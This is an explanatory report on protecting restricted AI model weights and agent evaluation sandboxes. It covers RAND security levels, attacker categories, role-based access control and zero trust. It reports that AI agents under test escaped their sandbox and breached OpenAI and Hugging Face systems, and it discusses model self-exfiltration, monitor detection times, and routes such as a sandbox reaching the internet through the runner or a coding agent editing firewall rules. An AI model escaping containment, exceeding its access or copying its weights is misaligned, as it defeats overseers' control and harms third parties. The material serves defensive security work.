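# Access control and isolation for restricted AI model weights and evaluation environments

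## What is being protected, and what do the basic controls do?

Access control governs who may use a computer system and what they may do there. Isolation limits which systems can exchange data at all. Companies that develop large AI models apply both to the weights of restricted models, which they do not offer for download, and to the environments where they or outside evaluators test a model by letting it run commands on real machines. The controls must keep unauthorized people and programs from reaching the weights, and keep a model under test from reaching other systems.

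### Weights and where copies of them sit

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Software combines them with a user's input to produce the model's answers, so anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without its developer. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, the largest models' weight files are terabytes in size.

RAND also compared the cost of building such a model with the cost of using a stolen one, at 2024 prices, and the gap explains why weights are worth stealing. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the architecture (the plan by which the numbers fit together), which may be possible to work out from the weights, and computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at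 under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

Weights are easier to guard than most of what an AI company knows, because a developer can keep them on a few secured servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research methods, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. It also notes that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so guarding the weights helps protect those methods too.

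Copies of the weights appear at every stage of a model's life. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, describe weights in training as short-lived and confined to a few tightly managed clusters. That description fits weights in chip memory better than weights on disk, because training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at a given moment. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, list frequent checkpointing among the ordinary demands of training.

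Some researchers need direct access to the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, lists fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) as work that requires it. Staff who just use a model inside the company need only a connection to a server that holds a copy. That server matters even if the model never goes on sale. The draft predicts that a developer close to automating AI research will get more value from internal use than from customers.

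Running a model as a public service creates more copies of its weights. Developers load finished checkpoints onto many accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, which they often rent from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. As Jain and colleagues point out, the developer then controls the software and the cloud company controls the hardware, while the weights stay in the chips' memory for as long as the service runs. If a customer or partner owns the hardware, the developer may control neither the machine nor the people around it, and has to rely on encryption, protective hardware and contracts.

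RAND recommended that developers centralise all copies of model weights on a limited number of monitored systems and cut the number of people with access. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* calls for keeping the weights of deployed models on secure servers, not on local devices.

### Why nobody can undo a theft

A company can disable a stolen password by changing it, but a developer cannot disable a stolen copy of a model, because the copy runs without contacting the developer. The thief can also pass on further copies. Because the original stays where it was, the theft may go unnoticed.

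By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

A thief can also get around the developer's safeguards. Filters on requests and bans on abusive accounts operate on the developer's own servers, so they do not apply to a stolen copy run elsewhere. Training can build other safeguards, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, into the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that whoever obtains the weights could remove these and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale.

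### Evaluation environments

An evaluation environment consists of the machines, tools and network used to test a model. Many tests now concern agents, which are models run in a loop with tools so that they can execute commands and use network services. To learn whether an agent can break into a computer network, evaluators have to give it one to attack. An evaluation environment that is meant to be sealed off is called a sandbox.

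The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own sandboxing tools in August 2025. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, testing agents is harder than running other untrusted software because evaluators cannot easily predict which tools a model will need, how skilled it will be, or whether it will pursue goals nobody gave it. AISI was then mainly worried about accidental damage to infrastructure, though it also ran tests of deliberate escape.

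Evaluators sometimes switch off a model's safeguards for these tests because a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. They need to know this because a thief, or a user who gets around the safeguards, would face no refusals. In 2026, for example, AISI ran cyber tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers (the filters that block help with hacking) disabled. The sandbox for such a test has to contain a model with fewer restraints than the public version.

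### A small example network

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones, for access, computing, data storage and management. The sketch below adapts their scheme to a hypothetical developer that also tests its models.

```
            INTERNET: customers, staff laptops
                           |
                       firewall 1
                           |
ACCESS        staff login, gateway for model requests
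                           |
                       firewall 2
                           |
WEIGHTS       weight store ---> model server
                                     |
                                 firewall 3
                                     |  prompts and replies
EVALUATION    sandbox <--commands-- runner


MANAGEMENT    accounts and roles, firewall rules,
              machine settings, logs
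              (connects to all three segments above)
```

When a researcher requests a checkpoint from the weight store, the login service first establishes who is asking, a step called authentication. It checks a password, a hardware key or, for a running program, a workload identity, which is a credential that proves which program is making the request. Multifactor authentication requires more than one proof of identity, so a stolen password alone is not enough. However, RAND judged that slightly more advanced tricks for deceiving employees get past the most common multifactor schemes.

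Authorization comes next and determines what the researcher may do. Under role-based access control (RBAC), each role has a set of permissions, and people or programs receive roles. In the example, an "evaluation engineer" might be allowed to send prompts to the model server but not to read files in the weight store. This follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends RBAC to keep unauthorized users away from data and functions. Authorization does not protect against a person who holds the right role and misuses it, or against an attacker who has taken over that person's account.

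Encryption protects the weights when someone bypasses the login, for example by carrying a disk out of the building, because the file is useless without the key. This protection weakens once the model runs. The computation requires full access to the weights, as Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference, so the model server must hold a usable copy. Confidential computing, in which hardware shields a running program even from the machine's operator, reduces this exposure. Jain and colleagues put the added delay at roughly 10 to 20 percent, and note that the weights are still unencrypted in the accelerator's memory, where access controls protect them.

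### Segments, firewalls and egress

Network segmentation divides a network into parts and allows only specified traffic between them. A firewall enforces the division by checking each connection against a list of rules and allowing or blocking it. A virtual firewall is software that runs in the host machine, the cloud platform or a virtual machine, rather than a separate appliance like a traditional firewall. This lets a developer filter traffic to and from a single server, as well as at the edge of the network.

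Firewalls block connections that no rule permits, but they let data through on permitted connections unless they also inspect it. RAND recommends scanning requests and responses for attack signatures, but such a scan finds only the patterns on its list. Segmentation also fails where there is a transitive path, a route to a forbidden destination through permitted intermediate systems. The sandbox in the sketch has no direct connection to the internet, but if the runner has one and forwards whatever the sandbox sends it, the sandbox can reach the internet through the runner.

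Egress is traffic that leaves a protected part of a network. Controlling it can help keep a stolen checkpoint from getting out and a tested agent from connecting to outside machines. The strictest ordinary rule is an allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and blocks all others, but it cannot prevent someone from sending the wrong data to a permitted destination. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists the size of the weights among the defender's main advantages, since a very large transfer is hard to hide. The paper does not cover theft through a developer's laptop or physical removal of the device that holds the model, both of which a filter on the server's own traffic would miss.

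An air gap removes the outside connection. The draft SL5 standard puts the whole development network behind an air gap and adds Weight Enclaves within that network, which are isolated areas for the weights and the few systems that must read them. The network may still span several sites joined by encrypted links. An air gap stops an attacker who works only over the internet, but people can still carry things across it, so Thiergart and colleagues require screening of all outside data before it enters. A public service can't run behind an air gap because its customers need a connection.

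The control plane consists of the systems that set network rules, identities and machine configuration, as distinct from the systems that do the work. In the sketch, it is the management segment. Keeping it separate prevents an intruder on an ordinary work machine from rewriting the firewall rules. An intruder who reaches the control plane, or a dishonest administrator, can change those rules without having to break through the firewall.

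Logs record logins, connections and commands. Staff can use them to notice an attack in progress or reconstruct it later, provided the attacker could not erase the traces, so RAND asks for backup storage in which nobody can change log data. Logs do not block attacks by themselves. After a theft of weights, staff may be able to identify the route and the account from a good log, but the attacker still has the copy.

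### Containers, virtual machines and the model server

In the evaluation segment, many sandboxes may share one physical machine, and the boundary between them is software. Most of the difference between the available boundaries concerns the kernel, the core of an operating system. *Isolation Levels*, a guide to the test platform of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, states that code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it.

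A container gives a program its own files and its own view of the system, but it normally shares the kernel with everything else on the machine. It keeps ordinary commands from reaching other programs but may not withstand an attack on the shared kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the layer beneath it to reach the host. METR's strict setting places sandboxes on hardened systems, including small virtual machines and a substitute kernel that handles the agent's requests in place of the real one. Virtual machines are a stronger barrier than containers but not a perfect one, and Guo and Tomlinson list escapes from both among the threats to AI data centres.

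Neither enclosure controls what an agent does with the access it legitimately has. AISI considers three aspects of isolation separately: which tools the model may use, whether it can escape to the host, and what it can reach over the network. A virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the host well but does little to limit what the model can reach over the network.

Both directions of protection apply to the model server, because testing a model requires loading its weights on a machine that the test can reach. A badly arranged test gives an agent a command line on the same machine as its own weight files. Tests usually avoid this by running the model on one machine and executing its commands on another. The model server receives and returns text. When a reply contains a command, the runner, the program that conducts the test, passes it to the sandbox, collects the output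 and sends that back to the model server as text. AISI's Inspect, a widely used framework for such tests, works this way, and METR's runner also calls the model from outside the sandbox. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox is then on a machine without the weights and still needs a way to reach the server that holds them.

This arrangement makes the runner a sensitive point because it handles output that the agent controls. AISI lists attacks on Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox as a possible future risk. The runner also needs its own network rules. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the Inspect documentation, cautions that cutting off a container's network access does not restrict the evaluation process or the model provider. Some providers run tools such as web search on their own servers, where the sandbox's rules do not apply, and METR advises evaluators to treat enabling such a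 tool as granting network access.

None of METR's hardened systems can pass a graphics processor through to the sandbox, so the part of a test that uses one runs in an ordinary container that shares the host's kernel. If that test also runs untrusted code, METR advises compensating by cutting off internet access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approval of the agent's actions, or using a dedicated machine.

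## Who might attack, and which attackers do the controls address?

The number of these controls a developer needs depends on which attackers it expects to keep out. A well-maintained login page may stop a hobbyist, but an intelligence service can bribe an employee or attack a supplier. AI companies and their critics take much of their vocabulary for describing differences between attackers from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

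### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to get closer to a model's weights, and sorted them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, for example through a flaw in software that nobody has updated
- taking over existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself, for example through a weakness in its encryption
- bypassing the main defences, for example through a less secure copy of the weights
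- attacks specific to AI, such as training a new model on the target model's answers
- reaching isolated data or networks, for example by eavesdropping
- physical intrusion, up to a military takeover of the site
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted job candidates

RAND listed attack vectors when it found evidence that attackers had used them. It also included some that most of the commenting experts considered new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence. Strong defenses against one category of attack do not protect against the others. For example, a company with excellent encryption can still lose its weights if an attacker bribes an engineer.

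RAND also defined five categories of attacker by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. The categories classify operations rather than organisations. A capable hacker group can count as OC2 when it attacks targets at random and as OC3 when it puts its full effort into one target. A leading state's standard operations are OC4, and its top-priority operations are OC5. Each category includes all the abilities of those below it.

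A security level is the protection a system needs to withstand the matching category of attacker. Each level keeps the measures of the levels below and adds its own.

| Level | Attacks it should probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts and untargeted attacks (OC1) | Access control, access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Moderate efforts by professional hackers (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside security reviews |
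| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, approval by several people, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies (OC4) | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | Advanced network isolation, and some measures that were not yet feasible in 2024 |

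RAND assigned each measure to the level matching the weakest category of attacker able to carry out the attack that the measure counters. It then adjusted the lists with its experts, partly to add overlapping defences in case one fails. RAND presented the result as an estimate of the minimum for each level, and explicitly not as a compliance standard. Later work on detailed requirements includes the draft SL5 standard and RAND's 2026 list of SL3 controls.

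Insiders are hard to place on a single scale of security levels. RAND excluded them from the threats SL2 covers, although it called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. It grouped them with criminal organisations at SL3 because defending against either costs about the same, even though the measures needed only partly overlap. A company that implemented only some of the SL3 measures could therefore be well protected against hackers but badly exposed to its own staff.

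### How RAND estimated what attackers can do

To produce these ratings, RAND asked its experts to score how feasible each attack vector was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It showed them the provisional scores, collected objections and held in-person workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The published ratings are rounded summaries of opinion and are not based on breaking into AI companies. RAND discarded an opinion only when known attacks contradicted it.

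In an example from the study's press release, an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software used to train and run a model. RAND (2024) put the most capable state's chance of doing the same above 80 percent.

These chances assume the target is an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, so they do not apply to a company with stronger defences. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remain. Each score is for a single operation, and an attacker who keeps trying has a better chance overall.

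The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed far more about states, physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence, which matter most for SL4 and SL5. They agreed mainly that they were uncertain about attacks specific to AI. The lower half of the scale therefore has firmer support than the upper half.

RAND thought its assessment was more likely to understate the threat than overstate it, because the most advanced operations often stay secret. It also warned against judging security by the price of an attack, since a state that has already built its tools can reuse them for much less than they cost to develop. The scores date from 2024, before AI models became strong at finding software flaws, so an amateur with help from such a model may no longer fit the bottom category.

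### Six attackers and the controls that matter

RAND's categories describe how capable an attacker is, but choosing controls also requires knowing the attacker's goal and starting point. The table compares six attackers on both and shows how the controls from the previous section apply to each.

| Attacker | Aim | Likely route | Controls that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Selling the weights, extortion, or using the model without safeguards | Stolen passwords, deceived staff, outdated software | Roles and segmentation limit what one stolen account can reach. Egress limits hinder copying, and audit can reveal it. |
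| Competitor | A comparable model at lower cost | Training on the model's answers; recruiting or bribing staff | Roles and audit apply to bribed staff. Copying through answers calls for monitoring and limits on customer accounts. |
| Insider | Money, revenge, a cause, or escape from blackmail | Access that comes with the job | Roles reduce that access, egress limits hinder bulk copying, and audit can deter or detect. Segmentation does little if the job includes the route. |
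| State | Military, intelligence or economic advantage | Any route in this table, plus unknown software flaws, eavesdropping and physical entry | Roles, segmentation, egress limits and audit all matter, but the attacker may get past any one of them. |
| Compromised supplier | Whatever the party that compromised it wants | A trusted update, component or service | Segmentation and egress limits restrict what a bad component can reach and send. Sandboxing helps if staff first run new software in isolation. |
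| Model under test | Completing its task, or possibly a goal nobody set | Flaws in the sandbox, permitted services, credentials within reach | Sandboxing comes first. Segmentation and egress limits contain an escape, roles limit its credentials, and audit helps if someone can act in time. |

The competitor's easiest route is distillation, which avoids the weight store. The attacker sends a model large numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy is imperfect, but the answers leave through the model's normal output connection, so a filter on the weight store does not detect the attack. RAND's SL3 includes limits on how many requests one set of credentials can make. OpenAI's *Security* page has a post dated 30 September 2026 on disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

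A compromised supplier is hard to stop with login controls because the developer already trusts it. Anthropic has responded by replacing outside software with its own, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. That can remove a route for attackers, but new code can have new flaws, which is why RAND advised companies at SL1 against building their own security products. Building software in-house looks more worthwhile for a company with a large security team, and Anthropic says its Claude models speed up the work.

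RAND mostly assumed that the attacker was a foreign state trying to steal weights unnoticed, which limits every row. Weights are much harder to protect when the developer's own government is willing to use its powers against the developer, since that government can act openly where the servers are.

### Why developers now count the model as an attacker

RAND's five categories consist of people and institutions, but other work on AI risk adds the model itself as a possible attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes containment as security against both theft and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to an outside machine.

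In July 2026, models with reduced safeguards got past the controls that isolated them during OpenAI's cyber tests, according to the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, and they did not take their own weights.

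Anthropic cited incidents of its own when it raised its rating of the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats weight security and sandboxing as defences against misaligned models, whose behaviour departs from what their developers intend.

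A model can be an attacker without malice, because a sandbox has to contain the agent whether it is pursuing a harmful goal or looking for any way to finish its task. Models differ from human attackers in several ways that affect the choice of controls.

In terms of access, an AI agent being tested resembles an insider more than an outside hacker. A hacker must first get code to run on the developer's machines, but evaluators let the agent run code and often give it credentials. Models that the developer uses for its own work start with even more access. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, consider the danger greatest where an AI system can change the company's code and infrastructure, and perhaps the process that trains and tests it.

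AI agents can move quickly, so monitoring has to detect them quickly. RAND noted that most advanced human intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, which gives investigators time to find them. The July agents went from escaping their sandbox to breaching Hugging Face in a little over 30 hours, too fast for weekly log reviews to catch them in time. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an improved monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already understood the incident when it ran the replay.

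A developer can also run many copies of a model at once. If 100 copies each make one independent escape attempt with a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Real copies are not independent, because they share the same weights and tend to try similar things, so the true figure could be much lower. It could also be higher if the copies exchange what they learn. OpenAI therefore checks whether its agents can reach other agents that its systems should isolate them from (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

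A company can vet employees and threaten them with prosecution, but these defences have no direct equivalent when the attacker is a model. The nearest substitute is training the model to behave as intended, and OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on that to prevent harm during research.

The defender has advantages over a model that it would never have over a spy. It can record everything the model does, stop it, and run it again under different conditions. OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models attack it.

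### What developers say they defend against

Anthropic has published the clearest list of attackers. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft that it first applied to a released model with Claude Opus 4. One version of Anthropic's policy summed up the security goal as "highly protected against non-state attackers". The more detailed scope included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and employees. It also included state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not states that develop a new attack for one company.

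In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from its coverage. Before then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. ASL-3 thus came close to RAND's SL3 for outside attackers but committed Anthropic to less protection against insiders.

Anthropic has since changed its commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

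Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind, it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. It recommends that the industry protect those models much more strictly, at roughly SL4.

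The gap is even wider for models that could automate AI research. For these models, the industry-wide recommendation is protection against theft by top states and against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the company's chief executive. Anthropic's plans for that stage include ambitious security research and AI analysis of logs from all critical development work, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. The mention of "SL4" in the policy is therefore not a description of Anthropic's current security.

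OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its commitments on what a model can do. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous area cannot reach users until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This second requirement therefore covers research clusters and evaluation environments.

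*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that as of the 2025 version, OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. The post also asked OpenAI to state which attackers it does and does not plan to withstand, and cited Anthropic's policy as the inspiration. Without such a statement, outsiders can't judge whether a theft would mean that a control had failed or that the attacker was never in scope.

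In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the Critical level in cyber capability as reasons for stronger protections.

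OpenAI treats the model under test as a possible attacker. In November it said that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now favours training frontier models without live internet access, and combines sandboxes with virtual machines and network barriers around the whole cluster.

Carlucci and colleagues modeled a typical developer using Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, regulations and other public documents. The documents described access controls, sandboxing and monitoring in some detail but were much vaguer about who writes the rules that those controls enforce. An allowlist can work as configured and still protect little if nobody is responsible for what goes on it. The researchers stress that companies may have people responsible for these rules without disclosing it.

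Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

These scores cover risk management as a whole, not just security. They also measure companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. The assessment predates the 2026 changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. Its most useful finding here is that phrases such as "as appropriate" leave outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its word.

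### How much protection is worth its price?

The main argument for expensive security is that states might steal model weights. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) says his main concern is that authoritarian governments could build stronger models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or severe repression. Theft would help them do this sooner because they would not have to train the stolen models themselves. Amodei runs Anthropic, which profits from keeping its models closed, but he rejects a ban on open-weight models in the same post.

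The main counterargument comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these models trail the best closed models by about four months. If so, a thief gains only a few months before a similar model is free. According to Mathur, Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. Even on Amodei's estimate, secrecy protects a model's lead for a year at most.

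A lead of a few months may still be worth a great deal. Estimates of the lag usually compare models that people can use, but a thief might take one that the developer has held back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Time could also become more valuable. Anthropic warns in its policy that automating AI research could make every other threat it lists develop very quickly, so a short lead might grow into a long one. A secure cluster also protects every model that passes through it, so its cost should not be weighed against a four-month lead on just one model. These arguments depend on forecasts, while the four-month lag is an estimate from current models.

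These measures already take computing power, time and staff. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. It also set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

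Outsiders have to take some of this on trust because both the original training date and the new one come from Anthropic, as Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. The post adds that Anthropic's stock market prospectus had already disclosed the delay to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so the delay is more likely to be real.

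Competition also explains why companies hesitate to pay for SL4 or SL5 if their rivals do not. If one developer slows down to secure its weights, a state can steal from a less secure rival instead. Anthropic uses a broader version of this argument to justify leaving its strictest measures as recommendations. The argument has merit, but any company could use it to postpone spending indefinitely. It is also weaker for cheaper measures. In 2024 RAND judged that companies could, within a year, centralise their weights, reduce the number of people with access and start insider threat programmes. These steps stop many non-state attackers, whatever rivals do.

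The four-month lag before a comparable model becomes free to download doesn't reduce the need to contain agents during tests, because an agent that escapes and breaks into another company's systems does damage at once. Developers can reasonably disagree about how much to spend on protecting their weights from a state, but they still need a sandbox that contains the agent.

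## How do roles decide who and what can reach the weights?

A dishonest employee, a spy with a stolen password and an agent under test all start with access that the developer granted to someone. The harm they can do depends on how much that access covers. Role-based access control (RBAC) limits that access, and its formal definition lets a developer check whether a set of roles keeps a given person away from the weights.

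### Users, roles and permissions

NIST's *RBAC Library* lists *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992), by Ferraiolo and Kuhn, as the original paper on the method. Under discretionary access control, a user who controls access to a file can let other people open it. The paper argues that this suits many organisations poorly, because employees work with data that belongs to their employer. In its hospital example, a doctor can prescribe medicine but cannot pass that power on to a nurse. Similarly, a researcher who is allowed to read a checkpoint should not be able to give a colleague permission to read it.

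The usual notation comes from Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*. It uses four sets:

- U, the users
- R, the roles
- P, the permissions, each of which allows a particular action on particular objects, such as reading one checkpoint
- S, the sessions, each of which is a period of work by one user

Two lists of pairs connect them. UA ⊆ U × R records which users hold which roles, and PA ⊆ R × P records which roles carry which permissions. At the start of a session, the user activates some or all of the roles they hold. The central rule is then:

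```
User u may do p only if u has an active role r
with (u, r) in UA and (r, p) in PA.
```

Suppose Mira is both an internal evaluator and an interpretability researcher. On a day when she only runs tests, she activates only the evaluator role. If a faulty script in her session then tries to read a checkpoint, the request fails, even though her researcher role would permit it. An intruder who controls her login could still activate the researcher role, because basic role-based access control lets users activate any role they hold. A developer can make this harder by requiring another hardware-key check before the researcher role becomes active.

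"Only if" means that holding the right role is necessary, but the developer can add further conditions. Ferraiolo and Kuhn give the example of a trainee supervisor who has the supervisor role but can use only part of it.

By 2001, software vendors were selling role features without agreeing on what a role was. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) offered a common definition. The model became a US national standard, ANSI/INCITS 359-2004, in 2004.

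### Senior roles and conflicting roles

Roles can form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits every permission of the roles below it. Administrators then don't have to re-enter common permissions for each role, but people can end up with access that nobody meant them to have. If a "research lead" role sits above the interpretability researcher role, the lead inherits permission to read weights whether or not the job requires it.

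Sandhu and colleagues use private roles to keep a lead from inheriting researchers' permission to read weights. The developer moves that permission out of the ordinary researcher role and into a new private role, which also inherits the ordinary role's remaining permissions. Researchers hold the private role, while the lead inherits only from the ordinary one.

Separation of duty prevents one person from carrying out every step of a sensitive process. The 2001 proposal defines it with a set of roles and a number n. Under the static version, nobody may hold n or more roles from the set. With n = 2 and the roles "export requester" and "export approver", nobody may hold both, so moving a checkpoint out of the weight store takes two people. The dynamic version lets a person hold both roles but not activate them together. Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe a more flexible rule, under which a person may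 use both roles but not approve their own request. To enforce this rule, the system has to compare the requester's and approver's identities as well as their roles.

Role hierarchies can undermine this protection because a manager whose role sits above both export roles inherits both. Sandhu and colleagues let each organisation decide whether that was acceptable. The static rule in the 2001 proposal also covers inherited roles, so it forbids the combination.

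Separation also fails if one person has two accounts, so Sandhu and colleagues require exactly one identifier per person. A coding agent with its own account can create the same problem, because the engineer who directs it could have it request an export and then approve the request herself. When enforcing separation, the system should treat the agent's requests as hers.

### An example matrix

The matrix below shows how a hypothetical developer might apply RAND's advice to limit access to the weights by role.

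| Role | Read weights | Run the model | Change network rules | Read logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining engineer | Current training run only | Yes | No | Training logs |
| Inference operator | No | Yes, and start or stop model servers | No | Server logs |
| Interpretability researcher | Model under study, during the task | Yes | No | Own jobs |
| Internal evaluator | No | Yes | No | Evaluation logs |
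| Outside evaluator | No | Assigned model, until the test ends | No | Own tests |
| Coding agent | No | Only if the task requires it | No | Logs for its task |
| Network administrator | No | No | Yes | Network logs |

Four of the roles can run a model but can't read its weights, because a permission can cover using one program on certain data rather than accessing the data itself. Ferraiolo and Kuhn give the example of a bank where a teller and an accounting supervisor need the same read and write access to the same files. The teller's program records deposits, while the supervisor's program makes corrections. In the matrix, the "run the model" permission covers only exchanging text with the model server, which reads the weights under its own identity.

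The matrix bars the inference operator from reading the weights, but this rule is harder to enforce. An operator with full control of the server's operating system can still read them from its disk or memory. Ferraiolo and Kuhn designed their model mainly for applications, not for general-purpose operating systems. The developer therefore has to give the operator a narrower tool that can start, stop and inspect the service, or shield the running program with confidential computing.

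RAND recommends using roles to restrict who may start or modify a training run. Someone who can change the training code may be able to save an extra checkpoint where they can read it, even if their role does not let them open the weight store.

The network administrator's permission to change network rules is the most powerful entry in the matrix. If the weight store trusts every machine on its segment, the administrator can open a route from their own computer and read the weights. If the store also checks roles, the administrator must also add the pair (administrator, interpretability researcher) to UA, the list of user-role assignments. Anyone who can edit both the network rules and UA can grant themselves every other permission in the matrix.

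Sandhu and colleagues keep administrative permissions in separate administrative roles. If a developer also bars administrators from holding ordinary roles, the administrators can manage access to the weights without having it themselves. Administrators must not be able to remove this restriction, or they could give themselves access. Sandhu and colleagues put a single chief security officer at the top of the administrative hierarchy. That gives one person a lot of power over the weights, which is one reason to require dual authorization for changes to the rules.

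A coding agent can gain the same power indirectly. If the developer keeps its firewall rules in a repository that the agent can edit, and its systems apply edits without human review, the agent can change network rules despite the "no" in its row.

### From a role to a network connection

On a traditional office network, a firewall protects the edge and the machines inside largely trust one another, so an intruder who takes over one laptop can often move on to others. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's reference text on the main alternative to this design, compares it to an airport, where passengers pass through security once and everyone in the boarding area then counts as trusted.

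Under zero trust, a connection earns no trust from its location. A request from a desk in the office has to meet the same requirements as one from a hotel room. When an interpretability researcher asks for a checkpoint, the process might run as follows:

1. Software on the researcher's laptop sends the request to a policy administrator, a program that passes it to a policy engine.
2. The policy engine checks the researcher's identity and role, the state of the laptop, and the requirements for that checkpoint. A laptop with missing security updates or unapproved software may fail.
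3. If the engine approves, the policy administrator tells a gateway in front of the weight store to open an encrypted connection for this session.
4. The gateway closes the connection when the work ends or the session times out. It also closes it if the researcher fails a repeated identity check or a security alert arrives.

NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) adds the user's location and consistency of behaviour to what an engine can check. The engine checks the device as well as the person, so a thief who has only a researcher's password should fail to get in from his own computer. Each resource needs its own approval, so a researcher who can reach one checkpoint must make a separate request for another.

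Short sessions also let a developer grant access for one task. A researcher's standing role might only allow them to request access. An approved request would then let them read one checkpoint for four hours. This reduces how long a stolen account is useful to an attacker.

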